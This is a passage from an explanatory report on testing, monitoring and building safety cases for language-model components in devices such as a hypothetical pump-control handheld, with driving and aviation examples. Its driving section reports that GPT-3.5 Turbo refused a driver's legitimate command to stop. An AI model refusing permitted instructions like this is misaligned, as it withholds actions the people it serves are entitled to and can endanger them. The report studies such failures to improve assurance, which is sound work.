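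Identical output helps investigators replay an accident and helps engineers see whether a change in behaviour is real. It doesn't make the output correct, because a component can repeat the same mistake on every chip. Two differently worded answers can both be right, so for free text it usually makes more sense to measure the failure rate on each device than to enforce identical wording.

For commands, comparing the outputs of two chips can save work because nobody has to decide the right command for each request. Suppose tests show that the assistant gets at most 1 request in 2,000 wrong on chip A, and a comparison shows that chips A and B choose different commands for at most 1 in 2,000. Whenever B is wrong, either A is also wrong or the two chips chose different commands, so B gets at most 1 in 1,000 wrong. If each of the first two bounds holds with 95% confidence, the bound for B holds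 with at least 90%. Establishing the comparison bound at 95% confidence takes 5,990 requests with no differences.

### The configuration that a result belongs to

A test result applies to a complete configuration. For the handheld, the company would record:

| Part | What the record specifies |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact file and its checksum, after any fine-tuning or repair |
| Format | The quantization method, the sample text it used, and the precision of the cache |
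| Runtime software | The program, its version and every default that affects the scores |
| Chip | The model of chip, and which of its processors runs each part |
| Prompt | The template, the list of commands and anything that software inserts |
| Decoding settings | The temperature, the grammar and the length limit |

Text that a template inserts into the prompt is easy to overlook. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the date changed and up to 37.6% of the outputs differed, which looked like a hardware effect. The pump company should keep the date in the prompt constant or test with many dates.

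The chip also determines whether the component meets its time limits. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) ran a 0.6-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on four phones. The fastest phone generated 72 tokens per second and the slowest 1.7, so a 60-token answer would take 0.8 seconds on the fastest. On the slowest it would take 35 seconds, even though the model is a fifth of the size of the handheld's.

Dai and Fan note that a label records the configured settings, which may differ from what the chip computes. They added components to two small models so that the models could report their own number format. The reports were correct in about 99% of trials on an ARM processor, but the method is unreliable for mixtures such as Q4_K_M and needs new calibration for each type of processor. A simpler check is to store the scores from a few fixed requests during testing and confirm that each handheld reproduces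 them, within a small tolerance, before it leaves the factory.

Results for the original 16-bit model are still useful for choosing which models to try, but the tests that support a claim about wrong commands have to run on the finished configuration. Those tests have to be repeated for a handheld with a different type of chip, or for the same handheld after a software update, because each is a new configuration.

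## How is assurance kept up after the device is in use?

After release, the pump company will fix faults, add pumps and install security patches, and technicians will find uses for the assistant that nobody planned. Medical regulators face the same problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, US regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely unchanged.

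### Which evidence lapses

| What changes | Evidence that lapses | Evidence the company can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Failure rates, confidence thresholds and checker miss rates measured on the old model | The hazard analysis, the requirements, the recorded requests with their agreed commands, and tests of the speech recogniser and interlock |
| Prompt wording | The same failure rates, thresholds and miss rates | All of the above, plus speed and memory use if the prompt is no longer than before |
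| Manual | Results for requests whose prompt now contains different text | Results for requests whose prompt is identical |
| Operating system | Response times, and results that depend on the microphone, runtime software or chip driver | The rest, if stored test requests still produce the same transcripts and scores |
| How people use it | The overall failure rate | The failure rate in each condition tested separately |

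A new edition of the manual can affect commands as well as answers, because the prompt includes a passage from it. Software can build the prompt for every recorded request with both editions and compare the two versions. If 400 of 3,000 prompts differ, the company reruns those 400. The other 2,600 would give the same outputs as before, provided the temperature is zero and the device is unchanged.

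An operating-system update could change the microphone's noise suppression and cause the speech recogniser to get valve numbers wrong, even though the language model is the same. If the company relied on a model supplied with the operating system, an update could also replace the model's weights.

Changes in use are the easiest to miss. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that US quality rules for medical devices require new verification after a design change, but generative AI's performance can drift without one. The handheld's model is frozen, so it can't drift, but the mix of requests can change, for example if technicians start to make more requests beside a running pump. If the company measured the failure rate separately in quiet rooms and beside pumps, it can calculate the new overall rate from its logs without further tests, but it can't do this for a condition it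 never tested. Technicians may also come to trust the assistant and confirm commands without reading them. The model's failure rate would stay the same, but people would catch fewer of its errors.

### Regression testing when outputs vary

A regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi and Da Silva (2025) compared versions of code-writing models and found that one kind of fine-tuning increased syntax errors by up to 12%. Zhou recommends running a fixed set of regression tests whenever the model, prompt or documents change. The tests check for new factual errors or weakened refusals, not differences in wording.

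A language model that samples its words may pass a test one day and fail it the next without any update, so one newly failing test is not enough to show a regression, as it would be in ordinary software. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore defines a regression as a statistically significant fall in quality. *CASPER* (2026) builds on an earlier argument for testing "slices", or groups of related requests, because a single request is too small a unit and an overall average can hide a fault in one group.

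The company can run the same requests on the old and new versions and compare the results in pairs. Requests that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which version is better. Let b be the share that only the new version gets wrong, and c the share that only the old version gets wrong. If failures rise from 1% to 2%, b − c is 0.01. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the standard formula for McNemar's test, which compares paired results, gives the number of pairs:

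n = [1.645 × √(b + c) + 0.842 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

If the two versions fail independently, b = 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198 and c = 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, so

n = [1.645 × √0.0296 + 0.842 × √0.0295]² / 0.01² ≈ 1,830 pairs.

Fewer pairs are enough if the two versions tend to fail on the same requests. The formula gives about 860 pairs if the new version repeats 80% of the old one's failures, and about 620 if it repeats all of them. An exact test needs roughly 10% more pairs at such small counts. The company won't know the overlap in advance, so it should plan for at least 1,830 pairs, which take about three hours at three seconds per run.

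The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the size of the change. *AgentAssay* gives an example in which a customer-support system falls from 93% to 71% correct, and about 40 pairs would be enough to detect that drop. Detecting a rise from 1 wrong command in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 18,500 pairs.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the update is safe, because this test would miss one in five real doublings of the failure rate. Before shipping an update, the company should have to show that any rise in the failure rate is smaller than an agreed margin, which statisticians call non-inferiority. If both versions fail independently on 1% of requests, testing about 1,220 pairs gives the company an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 1 percentage point. Testing slices separately also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to 64% for 20 independent slices each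 tested at the 5% level.

Testing additional requests is usually more useful than running the same request repeatedly. For commands, the company can compare the exact output probabilities of the two versions instead of sampling.

Past failures should have their own tests. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record a run at each point where its result could vary. Engineers can then replay some of those points from the record and run the rest live with new code. After an incident, the pump company could replay the technician's words and the pressure readings while running the corrected software. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, the tests failed on faulty code and passed on repaired code every time, but the model calls were simulated. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds that no comprehensive framework yet handles this variation across prompts, models, tools and surroundings.

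The company also needs freshly recorded requests to test each major update, because a collection of old failures is not a random sample and developers may end up fitting the prompt to it.

### Monitoring a device that is often offline

An offline handheld can still log each request. The log could include the transcript, prompt, output, sensor readings and configuration, any check that blocked the output, and whether the technician confirmed or cancelled the command. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* recommends recording similar details, including the decoding settings and model version. At 4 kilobytes per request and 50 requests a day, the text takes about 50 megabytes in a working year. Five seconds of uncompressed speech per request takes 160 kilobytes, so a year of audio would fill 2 gigabytes, more than the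 model itself. The company could keep audio only for cancelled commands and a random sample of the rest.

Logs may also contain a customer's private information. The handheld can upload daily totals instead of the logs themselves, such as the numbers of cancelled commands and blocked answers. A jump in these totals would show that something had changed but not what, so someone would still have to read individual records, with the customer's permission or on the customer's premises.

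Reviewing a sample of answers can find errors that no check or technician noticed. The handheld must choose the answers at random, before anyone knows whether they were good. If the company has firmly established that the fault rate is 1%, reviewing about 790 answers gives it an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. A fleet of 1,000 handhelds can collect that many in a day if each saves one answer, and reviewing 790 answers at two minutes each takes about 26 hours. The handhelds that rarely connect may be in the deepest basements, where conditions differ most from the tests, so the company should check which devices are missing from its sample.

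User reports cost less, but people mostly report errors they can recognise. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, suggested combining error reports with periodic review of chat transcripts. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation, because manufacturers don't have to report it.

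Staged release is especially valuable when log uploads are delayed. Suppose an update causes 1 wrong command per 100 requests and the handhelds upload their logs once a week. If the company updates all 1,000 handhelds at once, they will process 250,000 requests in five working days and send 2,500 wrong commands before the company has a full week of logs. If it updates 20 first, those 20 will send about 50 wrong commands in that time. They should go to technicians at different sites, because faults can depend on the speaker or the room.

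The company also needs a way to switch off a feature on a handheld it can't reach. It can set permission to use the feature to expire if the device hasn't connected for, say, 30 days. NASA recommends circuit breakers, which stop a function automatically when safety measurements pass a limit. In the earlier example, the source check blocked about 3.6 of 50 answers a day. A rule that switches off free-text answers after 12 blocked answers in one day would trip by chance about once in 5,000 days on a single handheld, or about once a week across the fleet. If a bad update raised the share of blocked answers to 30%, the rule would trip on most days.

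Rolling back to the previous model requires 1.5 GB of storage for the old file. The old test results apply again only if the prompt, runtime software and operating system also match the old configuration.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's experience with news alerts shows how monitoring can depend on outsiders. In late 2024, iPhones condensed several notifications into one short summary on the lock screen. Willison (2024), a software developer, understood that Apple's 3-billion-parameter model produced the summaries on the phone.

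One summary, shown to some BBC readers under the BBC's logo, falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) mentions two other false alerts under that logo, including one that Luke Littler had won a darts final that had not yet been played. Willison describes another, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested". Omitting "warrant" changed the meaning, much as omitting "not" from a maintenance instruction would.

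Publishers and journalists exposed the errors. The BBC complained in December, and Apple did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple then promised an update to make the role of AI clearer, but Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* notes that it did not offer to suspend the feature. A label warns readers but doesn't make the summaries more accurate, and the criticism continued.

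In mid-January 2025, about a month after the Mangione alert, Apple disabled summaries for all news and entertainment apps in test versions of its next software updates, including iOS 18.3. Apple told the BBC that these summaries would be "temporarily unavailable" while it worked on improvements. Summaries for other apps continued but appeared in italics. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* adds that the update warned of possible mistakes and let users turn summaries off from the lock screen. In July 2025, Apple brought news summaries back as an option in a test version of iOS 26, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

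The published reports don't include the feature's error rate. If 10 million phones each showed five news summaries a day, an error rate of just 1 in a million would produce 50 false summaries daily, so a handful of complaints could come from a very low error rate or a much higher one. Reporters Without Borders told the BBC that Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, but no amount of testing could show that a language model meets that standard. Apple could have set a maximum rate for false summaries and measured the actual rate on a random sample of public headlines, without reading anyone's private notifications.

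Apple could, usefully, turn off summaries for news apps and leave them on for other apps. But the change came with a software update, so phones presumably kept producing news summaries until their owners installed it.

### Approving future changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for specified future changes when the FDA first authorises a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out their contents, and the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same parts:

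- A description of each planned change.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks.

The 2024 guidance recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and every change must stay within the device's intended use. In one hypothetical example, software that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable may learn from new data to give fewer false alarms, provided that its ability to detect real emergencies stays within a stated margin. The manufacturer must submit a new application if it also wants to claim that the software predicts emergencies before they start. In another example, a planned change requires a new application only because the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard in the tests.

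Manufacturers have used these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity and do no worse in patient subgroups. These criteria were practical because the tool performs one narrow task.

If the handheld controlled hospital infusion pumps instead of industrial ones, a plan could plausibly cover new handhelds whose microphones and chips meet stated minimums. One of the FDA's examples allows new smartphones on similar terms, and the guidance also mentions updated operating systems. The plan might also cover rewording the prompt for the twelve commands, since the company can set the test requests, the correct outputs and the pass mark beforehand.

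Replacing the language model fits such a plan much less well. "Any model that passes our tests" describes a test rather than a specific change, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is not permission for "unrestricted model replacement". Tests for the twelve commands could still cover most of what matters about a replacement. For free-text answers, the company has no complete oracle for setting a pass mark, and a new general model may give advice outside the intended use that the old one never gave.

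Many manufacturers don't control when their model changes. In a 2024 paper for its advisers, the FDA warned that a manufacturer may have little control over a general model from another company but remains responsible for the device. At that time, the FDA had not authorised any device whose AI keeps learning in use. A company that stores a fixed copy of the model on the device avoids unannounced updates, but it still has to decide when to adopt a new version.

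The FDA returned to the question in August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change its policy. In the paper, the FDA treats change control plans as one option and asks how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows a similar exchange, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it.

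## How is the evidence assembled into a safety argument?

The pump company could by now have bounds on the rate of wrong commands, miss rates for its checkers, comparisons between chips and a monitoring plan. Each supports a narrow claim, but none is enough to show that the assistant is acceptably safe. A safety case connects them by stating the overall claim, breaking it into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Many other industries now use them, partly in response to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

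### Claims, arguments and evidence

The argument in a safety case is the reasoning that links evidence to a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge between what people know or assume and the claim they are investigating. Writers sometimes leave it out. For example, Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise an AI safety case that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

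The safety case should also state its assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them more easily. For example, the handheld's bound on wrong commands assumes random sampling and a correct oracle.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which *ACCESS* (2024) describes as the most widely used notation for this purpose. By 2014, about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, illustrates the notation with a pump that gives insulin to patients. The solution and assumption below are invented to complete the example:

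| Element | Usual shape | Purpose | Insulin pump example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim | The pump is adequately safe for routine use |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Defines terms and limits | The user's guide defines "routine use" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how a claim divides into smaller ones | Argue over each credible hazard |
| Solution | Circle | Refers to evidence | A report on dose accuracy tests |
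| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | States what the argument takes for granted | The list of hazards is complete |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a small diamond below | Marks a claim that still needs support | The pump does not cause infection |

Arrows lead from each goal down to the strategies, smaller goals and solutions that support it. Hawkins divides the top claim into three, one each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The engineer then keeps dividing the smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

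"Adequately safe" in this example means that the risk from each hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British principle, the organisation responsible may stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Someone has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk, which is called residual risk.

Hawkins recommends separating the argument about risk from the argument about confidence. The risk argument includes the claim that a controller refuses to open a pressurised valve, and the confidence argument includes the calibration of the equipment used to test that claim. Mixing the two tends to produce long documents in which readers lose track of the hazards. A third argument covers operation, including what the design assumes users will do. For the handheld, it would include the claim that technicians read the confirmation screen.

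### A car that takes spoken commands

Feakins and colleagues, in whose driving experiment the command "Stop here please" was refused, used GSN to identify the evidence such a system lacks. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns speech into vehicle commands. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes the driver's words. A language model reads the transcript with a prompt written for the driving scenario and selects a script, which then operates the vehicle.

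The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop's microphone for each of four models, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking. They compared the chosen scripts with those that a simple set of keyword rules selected:

| Model | Agreement with keyword rules | Mean response time | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 (57%) | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
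| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 (63%) | 17.5 seconds for the language model alone | 105.1 seconds |

At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 25 metres in 1.8 seconds, 51 metres in 3.7 seconds and nearly 1.5 kilometres in 105 seconds.

Agreement with the keyword rules doesn't measure accuracy, because the rules were sometimes questionable. For "Please speed up", the rules specified a lane change to the left. All four models gave the same answer, and each earned a point for a manoeuvre that the driver hadn't mentioned. For "The front vehicle is weird", the rules and the other models changed lanes, so GPT-5.2's decision to adjust the speed counted against it, although that may have been more cautious.

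The sample is also too small to rank the models. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 51–85% for the highest score and 37–75% for the lowest. The models received different transcripts because the researchers spoke the commands again for each model. Whisper's average word error rate was 9% in the Gemini run and 17% in the GPT-5.2 run. Replaying one set of recordings would have removed that difference. All four models have since been superseded, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

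Feakins and colleagues aimed to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example of each, so they don't offer the results as failure rates. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to stop. In another, Whisper returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. In the Gemini run, Whisper transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as "you". Gemini still chose correctly to stop, but nothing in the transcript supported that choice. Given either transcript, a safer component would ask the driver to repeat the command.

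### The claims left without support

The top claim in their diagram concerns the whole feature, within a particular vehicle and a defined use. Below it, they examine one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two possible causes. One is value misalignment, meaning the model's behaviour doesn't match human values or the driver's intent. The other is latency, or slow response. The diagram draws on the automotive standards ISO/PAS 8800 for misalignment and ISO 21448 for latency.

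The test results leave several claims without adequate support:

| Label in the diagram | Subject of the claim | Why support is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| G2.1 and G2.2 | Choosing a suitable model and evaluating it | A model refused a legitimate command to stop |
| G2.6 | Evaluation and fine-tuning for the vehicle | Models often chose scripts that differed from the baseline, and nobody had fine-tuned them for this use |
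| G2.7 | A safety monitor | It is unclear how the monitor would work |
| G3 and G3.1 | Control of delay | Mean responses took seconds, and one took 105 seconds |

If G2.7 has no support, the claim above it is also unsupported, however many tests the developer runs on the rest of the system. Such a gap is easier to find in a diagram than in a long report.

The diagram also has a gap, because "delayed steering" doesn't properly describe a car that doesn't stop when told to, or one that moves left when the driver says right. A full safety case would need separate claims for those events. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only a few of the possible hazards.

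### What a local model would change

A model that runs in the car avoids network delays and the wait in a data centre's queue. The study's times for the language-model stage include both delays as well as the computation, so they don't show how much time a local model would save. At the 0.03 seconds per token estimated for the handheld, a five-token command would take 0.15 seconds to generate, plus the time to read the prompt. The developer could also cap the generation time by limiting the number of tokens.

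Speech recognition would still add a delay, which averaged 1.2 to 1.6 seconds in these tests. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 17 to 23 metres in that time. A local model that reasons at length before answering could also be slow, since generating 1,000 tokens at 0.03 seconds each takes 30 seconds.

Moving the model into the car wouldn't by itself prevent a refusal, a wrong lane change or a response to an empty transcript. A model small enough to run there might make more of these errors. But the carmaker could freeze the version it tested, as the pump company can.

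### Accepting instructions as well as refusing them

A driving system can fail by obeying an instruction or by refusing one. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses both failures for SimLingo, a single vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions with a commentary. Talk2Drive instead passes text from one program to the next.

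Yu and colleagues start with a standard automotive hazard analysis. They list five functions, such as processing camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. They work out what would happen if a function failed in each situation, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the danger would be. They extend the standard analysis with a list of "safe events", which describe what should happen when the system follows a safe instruction.

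They use this to build two patterns, which are reusable arguments with blanks for the details of a particular vehicle. The first supports the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the second supports the claim that it accepts suitable ones. A car that refused every instruction would meet only the first claim. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal to stop would count as evidence against the second. The pump company needs to make both claims about its handheld.

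The patterns depend on someone deciding which instructions are safe, but an instruction's safety varies with the situation. For example, "reverse" may be safe in an empty driveway but deadly if a child is behind the car. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions to future work.

Their safety case for SimLingo also has a top claim that is too broad: it says the system is sufficiently safe to use, but the accompanying context limits the case to a driving simulator called CARLA. One reason they give for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points, which affect a simulator's score but not a passenger's safety. Their procedure ends with a search of the system's documents for evidence to support each remaining claim. It includes no similar search for evidence against the claim, although they encourage analysts to repair weaknesses they find in the patterns. The Talk2Drive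 diagram covers fewer hazards but shows what is missing more openly.

### Adding ethical and social claims

Both driving arguments are mainly about physical harm. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader structure that is balanced, integrated and grounded. It is balanced because it treats safety alongside issues such as privacy and equity, and integrated because it brings technical, ethical and social claims into one traceable argument. It is grounded in established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk. The SimLingo patterns could supply one branch of such an argument.

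The broader structure would matter even for a pump assistant. The assistant could meet the overall limit on wrong commands and still have a high error rate for technicians with a particular accent, just as it could for a rarely used command. A claim about equity would require the company to measure those technicians' error rate separately. A claim about privacy would cover the recordings that the handheld keeps for monitoring.

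The drawback is that the safety case becomes longer and includes more claims for which nobody has agreed a pass mark. Hawkins recommends focusing on hazards, and keeping these claims in their own branches would help preserve that focus.

### Recording doubts

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. In an example from *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

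Some defeaters contradict a claim directly. For example, a log showing that the handheld opened valve 8 after a request for valve 3 contradicts a claim in the safety case that this cannot happen. Others weaken the link between the evidence and the claim. If testers made every recording in a quiet room, their results may be correct, but they don't support a claim about noisy pump rooms. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares the search for defeaters with the search for hazards in a critical system, and presents it as a way to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

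Before version 3, GSN had no symbol for a doubt. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes a project that used context boxes attached to evidence instead. Version 3 added a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for a defeated element, according to *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which maintains the standard. Under the procedure in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), if an investigation upholds a doubt, the affected part of the argument becomes "unsupported".

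These symbols record that a doubt exists, but not who raised it or why the team dismissed it. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording doubts more fully. Their card has entries for who, what, when, where, why and how, including the contributor's expertise, the software version, the severity of the problem, the limits of any remedy and the remaining risk. It also keeps rejected arguments, because a later reviewer may disagree with the rejection.

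A team could still misuse such records by raising and resolving 50 trivial doubts, which would make the safety case look well tested while a serious doubt remained unexamined. Requiring a severity rating and a written reason makes this harder to hide, but the team that wants approval may also assign the ratings. Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards in two case studies and leave user studies to future work, so it isn't yet known whether the cards help reviewers find more faults.

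### When a tidy argument hides weak evidence

A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 despite having a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case missed the main dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

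The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects to safety cases more generally. According to Hawkins, her concerns include confirmation bias and the practice of writing the case after the design is finished. A mailing-list post that appears to be hers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, adds that reviewers are prone to the same bias as authors. Leveson has also written that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation, so a comparison between industries can't show that safety cases caused the accidents.

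Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept confirmation bias as a credible concern, but reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Hawkins proposes a method that addresses both confirmation bias and late writing. After each level of the argument, the team looks for challenges to it before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the team updates it when the system or its use changes.

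A similar dispute has arisen over the most capable general AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. They accept part of his criticism because they find that many safety cases for such models deal mainly with whether to release a finished system, which risks producing "paper safety".

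Starting early answers the complaint about late paperwork, because engineers can still change the design when a claim is weak. The reply to confirmation bias is less complete, as there is still little evidence that the method finds dangers engineers would otherwise miss. Hawkins illustrates it with a simplified insulin pump and does not compare it with other methods. In the Talk2Drive study, people who hadn't built the system wrote the argument and left its gaps visible. Such independence probably matters more than a better notation, and the GSN standard itself emphasises that notation alone doesn't make a good argument.

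### A short argument for the pump assistant

The pump company's top claim, G1, could be that the handheld is acceptably safe when trained technicians use it in English on the listed pumps. The context would specify the exact weights, prompt, software and chip. The strategy would be to argue over each hazard:

| Label | Claim | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2 | At most 1 request in 1,000 sends a wrong command or target | 2,995 independent requests without a failure on the finished handheld | Supported with 95% confidence, if the requests represent real use |
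| G3 | No command opens the bleed valve at 2 bar or above | Tests of the rule check and the controller's interlock | Supported, if the pressure sensor works |
| G4 | Free-text answers don't omit or reverse a safety instruction | The measured miss rate of the source check | **Weakest link** |
| G5 | The company can detect and withdraw a faulty update | Staged release, sampled logs and permissions that expire | Supported for faults frequent enough to appear in the sample |

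G4 is the weakest link because the company has little evidence about the most dangerous faults. Suppose it collects 200 faulty answers, of which five omit a "not", and the source check catches all five. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate for that fault is

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%.

The check could therefore miss nearly half of such answers in use. Further tests of the twelve commands would strengthen G2 but not G4, and G1 depends on both.

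The company could record the doubt on a card like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | An answer may omit "not" and still pass the source check |
| Who? | A test engineer with experience of pump maintenance |
| When? | During the review of 200 faulty answers, before release |
| Where? | Free-text answers about valves |
| Why? | A technician could open a pressurised valve, and five examples are too few to show that the check works |
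| How? | Show the manual's own wording for every valve procedure; review again if the manual, model or checker changes |

The remedy is to change the product so that, for valve procedures, the model chooses a section of the manual and the software displays it unaltered. G4 would then need a claim that the assistant chooses the right section for the right pump. Experienced technicians can pair recorded questions with the correct sections, so the company could test that claim by counting errors, as it does for commands. Technicians would no longer get a short, conversational answer for these procedures, in which a missing word can injure them.

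## What do safety regulators accept?

So far the pump company has had to persuade only itself. Makers of aircraft equipment and medical devices must also persuade a public authority or an approved outside body, and carmakers must be ready to defend their evidence to one. As of late 2026, none of the regimes compared here has finished rules written for language-model components.

Much of what regulators have published on the subject isn't legally binding. Guidance describes one acceptable way to meet a rule, and a company can usually propose another. A draft shows what an authority is considering, and the authority may change or withdraw it. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law makes them compulsory, though following one is often the easiest way to satisfy an authority.

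| Field | Who decides | Main evidence | Are generative models covered? | Products with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EU) | The aviation agency EASA, with national authorities | A safety assessment, plus evidence about data, testing and the human role | Not in the first proposed rules | No approved aircraft system in EASA's 2026 papers |
| Road vehicles | National approval authorities in Europe; manufacturers themselves in the US | Tests, audits and a safety argument | No rules specific to them | On sale, mostly as voice assistants |
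| Medical devices (US) | The FDA | Comparison with an existing device, or clinical evidence | Yes, if the intended use is medical | None by October 2023; later status unclear |
| Medical devices (EU) | A notified body, for all but the lowest risks | Technical documents and a clinical evaluation | Yes, if the intended use is medical | At least one |
| EU AI Act | The maker or a notified body | Documents on risk, data, oversight and accuracy | Yes | High-risk duties don't apply yet |

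A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

### EASA's levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU and drafts the rules that they must meet. It classifies AI systems by how much authority people give them. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a post on a personal blog, explains how the agency's latest draft guidance subdivides them. The examples below imagine a version of the handheld for aircraft mechanics:

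| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts maintenance records overnight |
| 1A, assistance | Helps a person perceive something | Highlights a passage in the manual |
| 1B, assistance | Helps a person choose | Suggests the next step |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts towards a person's goal, under that person's oversight | Closes a series of valves while the mechanic watches and can stop it |
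| 2B, collaboration or teaming | Shares a goal and an understanding of the situation with a person | Searches for a fault jointly with the mechanic and adapts the plan |
| 3A, advanced automation | Acts with full authority, while a person can step in after an alert | Drains a system while the supervisor is in another building |
| 3B, advanced automation | Acts with nobody involved | Drains it with nobody on call |

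According to Halldale's training-magazine article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that the amount of assurance a system needs also depends on its effect on safety, as it does for conventional equipment. An assistant that suggests a cleaning schedule and one that suggests an emergency descent are both at Level 1, but a wrong suggestion from the second could bring down an aircraft.

Under the draft guidance, the developer starts by declaring an operating domain, which is the set of conditions the system is meant to handle, and shows that the data and tests represent it. This replaces the conventional aviation practice of tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do with learned weights. EASA told Halldale that organisations would also need traceable data, and training, validation and test sets that are independent of each other, and would have to set measurable performance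 indicators and watch for deviations in service.

Most of these requirements would be manageable for the handheld's twelve commands. But a company that builds on somebody else's general model can't meet the data requirement without the training records.

### Generative models in EASA's drafts

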